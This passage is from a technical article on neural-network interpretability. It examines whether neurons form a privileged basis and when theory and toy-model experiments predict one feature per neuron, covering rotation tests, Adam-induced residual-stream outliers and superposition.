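to the residual stream, where $g$ and $u$ are its two incoming weight vectors and $v$ is its outgoing one. Replacing $u$ with $-u$ and $v$ with $-v$ leaves this vector unchanged for every input but reverses the sign of the neuron's activation, $f(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. An activation of −2.64 becomes +2.64. If the neuron has one feature per sign, which of the two is positive is therefore an accident of training. The scale of $u$ is arbitrary too. The neurons are still special, and would be even without $f$, because the layer multiplies each coordinate of one projection by the same coordinate of the other.

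### Rotating trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the algebra on a five-layer convolutional network that classifies the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They transformed one layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and the earlier ones, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than random reordering and rescaling did.

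Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, went further with a similar network that had reached 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Accuracy fell badly, and by more in later layers. The error was about as high as if the frozen layers had kept their initial random weights.

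This is good evidence that later layers depend on a trained layer's axes, but weak evidence that each axis has a meaning. After a random rotation, every new pre-activation is a mixture of many old ones, and ReLU cuts off each mixture at zero, a cutoff the network wasn't trained with. That would destroy useful information even if the original neurons had no individual meaning.

The experiment also doesn't show that training has to arrive at one particular set of axes. Brown and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and paired up their neurons as well as possible. The correlation between paired neurons stayed nearly constant as the networks became up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, this correlation was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones. But the later neurons matched much better when the second network used frozen copies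 of the first network's first two blocks. Brown and colleagues concluded that the basis matters but no unique basis is required.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that neurons in image networks with different starting weights, architectures and training datasets matched better than randomly rotated versions of them did. This seems to be the opposite of what Brown and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible because their baselines differ. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, while *Soft Matching Distance* compared a trained network's own axes with rotated axes. Separately trained networks can share more neurons than expected by chance and still have largely different sets. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task.

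Godfrey and colleagues gauged how much the networks share by "stitching" the early layers of one to the late layers of another that had started from different weights. When an unrestricted affine map connected the two parts, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the map could only reorder and rescale neurons, the loss of accuracy was under 10% at all but one of the layers they tested. Many neurons in one network therefore have a rough counterpart in the other, but the match is far from exact.

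Only one of their experiments measured interpretability. It adapted Network Dissection's rotation test, which counts how many units match labelled visual concepts as a layer rotates. The count fell in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It didn't fall in a version of ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. This is what the symmetry argument predicts. But the two networks without the final activation function had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so their counts had less room to fall.

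Godfrey and colleagues are mostly careful about what this means for interpretability. In the abstract they "speculate" that intertwiner groups may justify the focus on neurons, and they describe the theorem about rays as elementary. But in the conclusion they claim experimental evidence that the groups do justify treating neurons as special. One experiment on three image networks seems rather weak support for that.

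### Moving the axes and removing them

Rotating a trained layer disrupts a network that already works. A cleaner test is to change the activation function before training and see whether the activations align with the directions it singles out. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with small autoencoders, which compress an image into a hidden layer and then reconstruct it. Bird applied tanh along other directions instead of to each neuron. In one network, the function singled out 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. Bird trained with ordinary gradient descent with momentum and used no normalisation or weight penalties, so that nothing else would favour particular axes.

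Bird rotated a narrow cone through the planes containing pairs of special directions and counted the activation vectors inside it to find where they clustered. After training, the count peaked regularly at the activation function's axes but not at the ordinary neuron axes. There were no such peaks before training. This suggests that neurons are special only because designers apply the nonlinearity along them.

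In some networks, however, the activations pointed away from the special directions. Within a network, activations could also cluster strongly around some special directions and not at all around others. In a larger autoencoder, Bird found some directions that seemed to have meanings, such as one that separated scenes containing sky or water from woodland. But Bird selected these by hand, several other directions responded to much the same thing, and some showed no clear pattern.

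A follow-up removed the special axes completely. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compares ordinary tanh with a version that changes only a vector's length:

$$f(z) = \tanh(\lVert z \rVert)\,\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The two functions agree along every neuron's axis but can differ a lot elsewhere. Ordinary tanh turns (3, 4) into roughly (1, 1), while the new function turns it into roughly (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as (3, 4). Since rotation doesn't change length, rotating before the new function gives the same result as rotating after it. In Bird's autoencoders, activations tended to gather in separate clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay spread out continuously with the rotation-symmetric version. A pair of functions based on leaky ReLU showed a similar difference. Bird also reports preliminary evidence that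 clustering is associated with worse reconstruction, so the structure that makes neurons easier to interpret may also make the autoencoder less accurate.

The rotation-symmetric function is still nonlinear, so layers that use it don't collapse into one. In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026), Bird used the function's symmetry to rewrite a trained layer of 100 neurons in entirely different axes. This changed the network's outputs by less than 0.001%, probably because of rounding. A single neuron in such a network has no more significance than in a linear one, so a deep network doesn't need a nonlinearity that makes single neurons special. Bird used small networks and didn't test whether such functions are competitive for large models.

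### The residual stream

The argument applies to the activations inside a transformer's MLP layer but not to the layer's output. The output matrix mixes the neurons, the result is added to the residual stream, and every component that reads from the stream starts by multiplying it by another matrix. If you rotated the stream and adjusted all those matrices to match, the model would still compute the same function. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits are smaller in MLP activations than in MLP outputs.

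Researchers disagree somewhat about how far such reasoning holds. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that Raghu and colleagues argued that representations should count as equivalent if an invertible linear map relates them, because the next linear layer can undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such maps affect training. The residual stream is a case where this objection matters in practice.

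Tim Dettmers noticed that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would spread across many coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated these extreme values in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had such values. The paper also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. Kurtosis should be about 3 for arbitrary axes, but it was much higher in the model's own axes and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

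They ruled out two possible causes. Replacing the model's normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike didn't remove the outliers, and rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They then trained a model in which every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through its own fixed random rotation. The outliers almost disappeared, and the model performed as well as the original. So transformers don't need special axes in the residual stream. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

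Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients are, so on the first step the updates are equally large for all weights. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam moves along (1, 1) in the rotated axes. In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. Plain gradient descent would move in the same direction in both cases.

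Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024) by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam and stayed at about the normal value with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is convincing for a small model, though they don't know exactly how Adam produces the effect. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes a similar effect in image compression, where Adam concentrates outliers on single axes and SOAP, an optimiser that works in rotated axes, spreads them out.

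Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating the whole parameter space slowed GPT-2's training by 16%. In the 2023 experiment, rotating only the residual stream did no harm. The two results are compatible because rotating all the parameters also mixes the weights of different neurons.

The effect should depend on the optimiser. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) classes RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor with Adam as dependent on the axes, and plain gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo as independent of them. It also tests an adjustable version of Adam that gradually removes this dependence while keeping the momentum and step size. In a matrix-recovery task, removing the dependence reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201. If the same mechanism operates in language models, a transformer trained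 entirely with Muon should have less pronounced axes in its residual stream.

A coordinate with huge values is special, but it need not represent anything in particular. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether residual-stream axes carry shared or interpretable information. They compared the axes of 12 language models, each with up to 3 billion parameters, with random rotations of those axes. When they matched single coordinates of one small model, Pythia-160M, with those of the others, the average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own axes and 0.25 after rotation. The correlation was higher in the models' own axes for every pair of models. For linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone, the models' own axes were ahead by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. The best rotation they could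 find did far better than both the models' own axes and the random rotations.

They also followed pairs of Pythia models through training. The advantage of the models' own axes over rotated ones grew from about 0.003 at the start, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 at the end, so most of it was learned. Adam is one possible cause. Another possibility, which de Varda and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that a coordinate receiving most of its input from a few MLP neurons comes to respond to some of the same things those neurons do.

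These effects are consistent but tiny, so they are compatible with *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher. The post found that the residual streams of nine Pythia models with different starting weights differed by what looked like a random rotation. Single coordinates of the residual stream are therefore slightly better than random directions, but still poor candidates for features.

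### Special axes and single concepts

The symmetry argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it applies equally to a ReLU layer with random weights, where no neuron has learned anything. It therefore can't show that a neuron represents a concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

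In the counting network for XOR, both neurons have special axes and are easy to interpret. But the output is the first activation minus twice the second, so the property the network was built to compute lies along a direction between the axes.

A special axis can also be polysemantic. Suppose a ReLU neuron responds to both cats and cars. Reordering and rescaling the layer's neurons would never separate the two, and a rotation that did would generally change what the network computes. The restriction on rotations therefore preserves polysemantic neurons as well as monosemantic ones. De Varda and colleagues similarly note of their own results that an axis can carry more information about a property than a random direction does without being dedicated to that property.

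## Theorems on when one neuron carries one variable

Even if a layer's axes are special, a neuron may respond to one thing or to several, so a proof that neurons are monosemantic needs further assumptions. Several papers since 2022 add such assumptions. Most assume that activations can't be negative, as in a ReLU layer, and that large activations are penalized, then derive the encoding of a given set of variables that minimizes the penalty. Under certain conditions, that encoding has one variable per neuron. These theorems are probably the best argument for the strong form of the premise, but trained vision and language models meet few of their conditions.

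### The cost of mixing independent variables

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, consider a layer in which each neuron is a weighted sum of $k$ underlying variables plus a bias:

$$h_j = M_{j1}s_1 + \dots + M_{jk}s_k + b_j$$

The variables are independent, and each has mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. No activation may be negative. The energy is the average of the summed squared activations. The layer must have a fixed total variance $C$, since otherwise a layer whose activations are always zero would have the lowest energy.

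A neuron's average squared activation equals its variance plus the square of its mean, and here the mean is just the bias. Independent variables sometimes all take their worst values at once, so the bias must be at least $a(|M_{j1}| + \dots + |M_{jk}|)$ to keep the neuron from going negative. Squaring that sum produces products of different weights, and the total energy comes to

$$\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

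Nothing can reduce the first term. The second term is zero only if each neuron has at most one non-zero weight, so in the code that minimizes their sum, each neuron carries at most one variable.

A second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the variables and has to reconstruct those mixtures from its hidden layer. The neurons with the lowest penalty still separate the variables if the variables' patterns in the input have equal strength and are at right angles. Neither theorem limits how many neurons carry the same variable. Four weaker copies can replace one neuron without changing the penalty, so a neuron that carries a single variable may not be the only one carrying it.

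### Which combinations of values occur

Independence turns out to be a stronger condition than the argument needs. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, compare a neuron that mixes two variables with a pair of neurons that carry one each:

$$h = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = w_1s_1 + b', \quad h'' = w_2s_2 + b''$$

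If the variables have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the variance of $h$ equals the variances of $h'$ and $h''$ added together. The two options then differ only in their squared biases. Each bias should be just large enough to prevent negative activations:

$$b = -\min(w_1s_1 + w_2s_2), \quad b' = -\min(w_1s_1), \quad b'' = -\min(w_2s_2)$$

Mixing is cheaper when $b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2$. If some input gives both terms their lowest values at once, then $b = b' + b''$, and its square is larger than $b'^2 + b''^2$. If no input does, $b$ can be smaller. Two datasets of four equally common points show both outcomes, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$:

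| Values of $(s_1, s_2)$ | Lowest $s_1 + s_2$ | Cost of mixing, $b^2$ | Cost of separating, $b'^2 + b''^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Separate neurons do better on the four corners, and the mixed neuron does better on the other dataset. One mixed neuron can't encode both variables, but the pair $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can. This pair has the same total squared weight as the separate pair, and its squared biases again add up to 4 for the corners and 1 for the other dataset.

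The variables are uncorrelated in both datasets, so correlation can't explain the difference. Correlation also doesn't necessarily cause mixing. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 40% of the data and the other two corners 10% each. The correlation is then 0.6, but separate neurons are still optimal because all four corners occur.

The general theorem applies to a layer that has more neurons than variables, is linear in those variables and must reconstruct them exactly. The variables' lowest values and correlations determine an ellipse, and the optimal neurons separate the variables if and only if this ellipse fits inside the smallest convex shape around the data. For both four-point datasets, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the square formed by the corners but not inside the diamond formed by the points of the other dataset.

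Extreme combinations are therefore very important, even when they are rare. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point changes the optimal code from separate to mixed. The code is this sensitive partly because it must reconstruct the data perfectly. When they allowed some error, the optimal code ignored points with very low probability.

### Nonlinear neurons

Both sets of proofs assume that each neuron is a linear function of the variables. Whittington and colleagues originally left this assumption out of their theorem about mixtures, and a later corrected version of the paper shows that the theorem is false without it. The counterexample is an ordinary ReLU code. Take two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, and rotate them to get $u = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Four neurons then compute

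$$\text{ReLU}(u), \quad \text{ReLU}(v), \quad \text{ReLU}(-u), \quad \text{ReLU}(-v)$$

Since $\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(-u) = u$, a linear readout recovers $u$ and $v$, and from them both variables. Every neuron mixes the two variables, but none needs a bias. The average energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same readout cost. The corrected paper proves that no non-negative code with that readout cost can have a lower average energy than 2/3.

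Four neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of $s_1$ and $s_2$ separately also have an energy of 2/3. So in this example, the energy argument favours neither mixed nor separate neurons once neurons can divide a variable between them by sign.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, work out when such a division pays. They consider one non-negative variable $I$ and neurons that may respond to it nonlinearly, as long as a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant recovers $I$. The cheapest code uses only neurons that increase with the variable if

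$$P(I = 0) > \frac{\langle I \rangle^2}{\langle I^2 \rangle}$$

where the angle brackets are averages. Otherwise some neurons signal high values and others low ones. For a variable that is 1 on a fraction $q$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, the right-hand side is $q$, so the code avoids the division when $q$ is below one half. Most nameable concepts are absent from most inputs, so this result is fairly encouraging for the premise.

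Experiments suggest that nonlinear networks also separate the variables, though less consistently across layers than the linear theorems imply. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers to convert one set of linear mixtures of the variables into another, with penalties on activations and weights. All the layers separated the variables, but with cubed inputs, only the later layers did. The researchers argue that the theory applies to the last hidden layer because it feeds linearly into the answer, while earlier layers must first undo the cubing and can't be linear in the variables.

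Dorrell and colleagues tested their corner condition on a ReLU network trained on images with a single bright pixel to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden neurons separated them. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the neurons increasingly mixed. Removing the diagonal didn't, and correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing than removing corners did. They found the same pattern in a nonlinear autoencoder and in a larger model that reconstructs images of three-dimensional scenes.

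Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back in at each time step, gave similar results when their outputs were waves. If one output is $\cos t$ and the other is $\cos 2t$, the two never reach their minimum together, because $\cos 2t$ is 1 whenever $\cos t$ is −1. ReLU networks mixed waves related in this way and separated waves whose frequencies had an irrational ratio.

### Recovering variables by learning to classify

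The energy theorems assume that the layer already represents the variables linearly. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that training a classifier can produce such a layer, then adds conditions that give one variable per neuron. In the paper's model, an unknown invertible function turns the variables $s$ into an input such as an image. A network turns the input into activations $h$, and a linear readout $U$ turns these into a score for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The true probabilities have the same form, $\text{softmax}(W^*s)$.

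At the global minimum of the training loss, a network with enough neurons predicts the true probabilities exactly. The logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is just the difference between the two scores. For any two classes $y$ and $y'$, therefore,

$$(u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot h(s) = (w^*_y - w^*_{y'}) \cdot s$$

where $u_y$ and $w^*_y$ are the rows of $U$ and $W^*$ for class $y$. The right-hand side is linear in the variables. Enough pairs of classes force the part of $h$ that the readout uses to be linear too, so $h(s) = As$ plus a remainder that has no effect on the answer. The network may be highly nonlinear, but it ends up undoing whatever nonlinear function produced the image.

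This gives the weaker form of the premise, in which each variable that matters for the labels lies along a direction, but a single neuron may still mix several variables. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) finds something similar in trained networks, where modules appear after applying an invertible linear map to a representation. The map couldn't create modules for arbitrary labels, so it seems to reveal structure that was already there.

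To get from directions to neurons, Zhou and Klindt add three conditions:

- The layer has *exact capacity*, meaning exactly as many neurons as variables, and the labels depend on all of the variables.
- Variables and activations are non-negative, and within each class the variables are independent and follow exponential distributions.
- Among the networks that classify perfectly, with a fixed amount of variance within classes, training selects the one with the lowest energy.

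Exact capacity leaves no room for the remainder, so $h = As$ with $A$ invertible. No entry of $A$ can be negative, because an input with only one variable present would then produce a negative activation. The energy is

$$2C + 2\sum_j \sum_{i<k} A_{ji}A_{jk}\,\langle r_i r_k \rangle$$

where $C$ is now the fixed variance within classes, $r_i$ is the average of variable $i$ within a class, and the angle brackets average over classes. Every term in the sum is zero or positive. At the minimum they are all zero, which means that each neuron has one non-zero weight. Since $A$ is invertible, no two neurons can share a variable, so each variable also gets exactly one neuron. This is the strong form of the premise in full.

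### Five variables and ten runs

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five variables, 100 classes and ten random starting points. They trained networks that were identical except for ending in either a ReLU or a linear layer. All of them recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map. They scored single neurons by matching each variable with a neuron and averaging the correlations, so that 1 means one variable per neuron. When the variables were sparse and non-negative, the ReLU networks slowly approached one variable per neuron, while neurons in the linear networks still mixed several. When the variables lay on a sphere, neurons in both kinds of network stayed mixed.

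Even with ReLU, success depended heavily on weight decay, which served as the energy cost:

| Weight decay | Runs that reached a score of 0.90 within a million updates | Median final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

At the highest weight decay, the contrast between the two kinds of network nearly vanished. In a separate set of runs, the linear layer scored 0.968, compared with 0.994 for ReLU. The theorem can't explain this, because neither the task nor weight decay favours any axes in a linear layer. Something else in the training must favour them. Adam is an obvious candidate, given its effect on the residual stream, but Zhou and Klindt didn't test other optimisers.

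They also broke their other assumptions one at a time. A correlation of 0.5 between variables within a class left the score at 0.968. Two alternative distributions left it above 0.98, but a third, the log-normal, lowered it to 0.668. Negative values lowered the score the most. Flipping a variable's sign 10% of the time reduced it to 0.770, and flipping it half the time reduced it to 0.049.

### Layers with too few neurons

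Zhou and Klindt prove that if the layer has fewer neurons than there are independent directions that the labels depend on, the best network is generally not linear in the variables. In tests with eight variables, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at widths of 2, 4 and 6, but not at 8. The variables in a layer that is too narrow can therefore fail to lie along straight directions, which violates even the weaker form of the premise.

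The outcome is better when the labels depend on many variables only through a few weighted sums of them. The layer then needs only as many neurons as there are sums. Suppose that at most $k$ variables are non-zero at a time. Any two inputs then differ in at most $2k$ variables, and two different inputs can produce the same activations only if their difference leaves every sum unchanged. If no such difference exists, each activation vector corresponds to exactly one sparse input, so the variables' values can be recovered even though the neurons mix them.

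With 16 variables and 8 neurons, sparse inference using the known matrix $A$ recovered the variables almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder explained only about half of their variance. When an algorithm learned the directions from the activations alone, the matching score was about 0.86 with one variable active at a time, and it fell as more became active. Researchers who train SAEs also have to learn the directions from activations alone, because they don't know $A$. According to *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), one type of SAE does find the right directions when the activations are sparse combinations of directions that are nearly at right angles.

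### When two networks must have the same neurons

Some recent theorems give conditions under which every optimal network has the same neurons, whatever those neurons represent. Dorrell and colleagues (2026) prove this for non-negative layers whose neurons respond differently enough from one another. For example, if two inputs to a two-neuron layer produce the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), any rotation other than a reordering of the neurons would make some activation negative. If the vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), they can be rotated by up to about 27 degrees without any activation becoming negative, so the neurons are no longer unique. The paper also extends the ellipse condition to variables whose patterns in the input overlap. This overlap can make mixed neurons optimal where separate ones would otherwise be, or the reverse.

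*Contravariance Theory* derives a similar result from the kink in ReLU. If an invertible linear map relates two networks' pre-activations at one layer, and another such map relates them at the next, then the kinks must line up, so the neurons must match one to one. This applies only to neurons the task requires, meaning those whose inputs cross zero and whose outputs later layers use. The guaranteed share of matching neurons is the number the task requires divided by the layer's width. If a task required 500 of an MLP layer's 3,072 neurons, the theorem would guarantee a match for only 16% of the layer. For networks without redundant neurons, a further theorem shows that agreement at the last layer implies agreement at earlier layers. In transformers, the matching applies to MLP neurons but not to coordinates of the residual stream.

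Uniqueness would be valuable because a neuron's responses would then depend on the task rather than on one training run. But it wouldn't guarantee that each neuron carries one variable, since two networks can share a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

### Whether trained models meet the conditions

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, doesn't have exact capacity. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, and it predicts one of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only differences between class scores affect the probabilities, so the labels can depend on at most 999 independent directions. Zhou and Klindt's theorem doesn't constrain the activations in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 1,049. Language models probably have too few dimensions instead. The smallest GPT-2 predicts one of about 50,000 tokens from a vector of 768 numbers, and the probabilities of real text very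 likely depend on more than 768 directions. That vector also belongs to the residual stream, so its coordinates aren't neurons. The theorem doesn't cover MLP neurons, because further nonlinear layers process their outputs. The earlier energy theorems allow spare neurons, but they still need at least one neuron per variable, which superposition rules out.

Training also doesn't reliably find the global optimum. Most of Zhou and Klindt's runs without weight decay had not reached it after a million updates, even with only five variables. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, gives a more extreme case, using addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. For a range of starting weights, a ReLU neuron stops activating and its weights stop changing while spread equally over all frequencies, rather than tuned to a single frequency as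 might be expected. An appendix by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol extends the result to ordinary gradient descent. An inactive neuron does little harm by itself, but a theorem about optimal networks doesn't apply to a network that stops short of the optimum. If networks did reach a unique optimum, separately trained copies would have the same neurons up to order and scale, but Brown and colleagues found that they don't.

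Other theorems, about training, avoid this problem but need highly structured data. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies how ReLU neurons specialise when the data fall into clusters. It assumes that each cluster has its own centre and its own direction that predicts the label, and that all of these vectors are orthogonal.

The theorems also assume a known list of variables, but nobody has such a list for photographs or text. Many natural candidates violate the corner condition because one concept implies another. Suppose that 30% of images contain an animal and 10% contain a dog. No image contains a dog without an animal, so one corner is missing. Neurons for "animal" and "dog" have an average energy of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, while neurons for "dog" and "animal but no dog" have an average energy of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Dorrell and colleagues' inequality fails here, so the optimal code includes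 a mixed neuron. "Animal but no dog" is a mixture by the theorem's definition, but a person could also call it a single concept. Zhou and Klindt concede that whether a true set of sparse variables exists is "perhaps a philosophical question".

An incomplete list of variables can also make a neuron that carries only one variable look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron tracked one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons tracking the third were mixed.

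Most recent language models have gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative. When negative activations are allowed, a neuron needs no bias, and mixing and separating require the same energy in both four-point datasets, so the energy argument gives no reason to expect one variable per neuron. The neurons' axes still differ from other directions, and Zhou and Klindt's result for linear layers suggests that training can align neurons with variables for reasons outside the theorem, but nobody has proved a comparable theorem for gated layers.

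Zhou and Klindt looked for indirect support in real networks. If neurons recover the true variables, more interpretable neurons should have closer matches among the neurons of other networks. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision networks and, more weakly, for three small language models. Between two macaques the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if networks tended to share their simplest detectors. Also, the units tested in the two vision transformers were coordinates of a residual-stream vector, not neurons.

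## Experiments on small networks whose true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the variables behind photographs or text, but an experimenter can generate artificial data from a known list and then check a trained layer against it. Some layers trained on such data have one feature per neuron and others don't, even when the architecture and task are the same.

### Five features in two dimensions

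Elhage and colleagues built their toy models to demonstrate superposition in networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input is a list of features. A feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into a smaller hidden layer $h$ and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

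Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction in the hidden layer, and the network recovers the feature along the same direction. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on features the experimenters declare important.

Suppose there are five features and two hidden dimensions. If the features are nearly always active, the network uses one dimension for each of the two most important features and doesn't represent the rest. Without the output ReLU, it does this no matter how rare the features are. With the ReLU, if the five features are equally important and each is active on 5% of inputs, the network represents all five, along directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

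Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with value 1, then reading along the five directions gives

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

because these are the cosines of the angles. The two values of 0.31 are interference from the first feature. A bias of −0.31 reduces them to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network reports the right feature and no other, but at only 69% of its value. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate by lengthening the directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, a value of 1 comes back as 1, though a value of 0.5 still comes back as less than 0.3.

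The scheme can fail when two features are active together. Suppose the first and third both have value 1, with directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31 as before. Their readings are 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, but the second feature's direction lies between theirs, so its reading is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, the network outputs a positive value for the second feature, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present. When each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only about 2% contain more, so such mistakes add less error overall than ignoring three features would.

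*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reached broadly similar conclusions with a different toy model. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), features in that model share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 18.

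The pentagon example shows that a trained layer can represent more features than it has coordinates. It doesn't by itself test whether post-activations are features, because the hidden layer is linear and the only ReLU is at the output. The coordinates of a linear layer are arbitrary, so the pentagon can sit at any angle.

### A ReLU in the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues then changed the hidden layer to $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$. They used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature 75% as important as the one before. At each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When the features were active often enough, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and at some levels of sparsity the network contained both kinds of neuron. Even the features that shared neurons were usually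 represented by a few neurons rather than the whole layer.

This is direct evidence that a nonlinearity in the hidden layer can align features with neurons. It is also evidence that the alignment depends on the data, since the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic while the architecture stayed the same.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in this test, which is that copying the input doesn't require a hidden nonlinearity, and the ReLU only makes copying harder. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive, so the neurons stay above zero and behave linearly. Without biases, a network with enough features can also behave linearly by averaging over many of them.

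Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that needs the nonlinearity. The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. Each neuron responded to one feature, but the absolute value, like the answer to XOR, lay along a direction between two neurons' axes.

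They also trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features at two neurons each. When features were frequently active, each neuron again responded to a single feature. When features were rarely active, the network shared neurons between them and approximated more absolute values than it had neurons. This is *computation in superposition*, where a layer uses shared neurons to calculate new quantities as well as to store existing ones.

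One pattern they found in the weights makes it clear how sharing can work. Suppose a neuron takes two features, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(2a - \tfrac{1}{2}b)$$

A neuron with activation $h$ adds $h/2$ to the output for $|a|$ and $2h$ to the output for $|b|$. If $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, then $h = 0.5$, so the neuron adds the correct 1 to the output for $|b|$ but also an erroneous 0.25 to the output for $|a|$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, then $h = 2$, so it adds the correct 1 to the output for $|a|$ but also an erroneous 4 to the output for $|b|$. A second neuron cancels this larger error by pushing the output for $|b|$ below zero whenever $a$ would interfere with it, and the output ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

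The first neuron's activation can be 0.5 because $a$ is 0.25 or because $b$ is −1, and telling which requires looking at other neurons. But every activation above 0.5 requires $a$ to be positive, so a researcher who looked only at the neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it detects $a$. Elhage and colleagues found many neurons like this, with a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. They note that neurons in language models often look interpretable at their strongest activations and much less so at weaker ones.

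### Whether training finds shared computation

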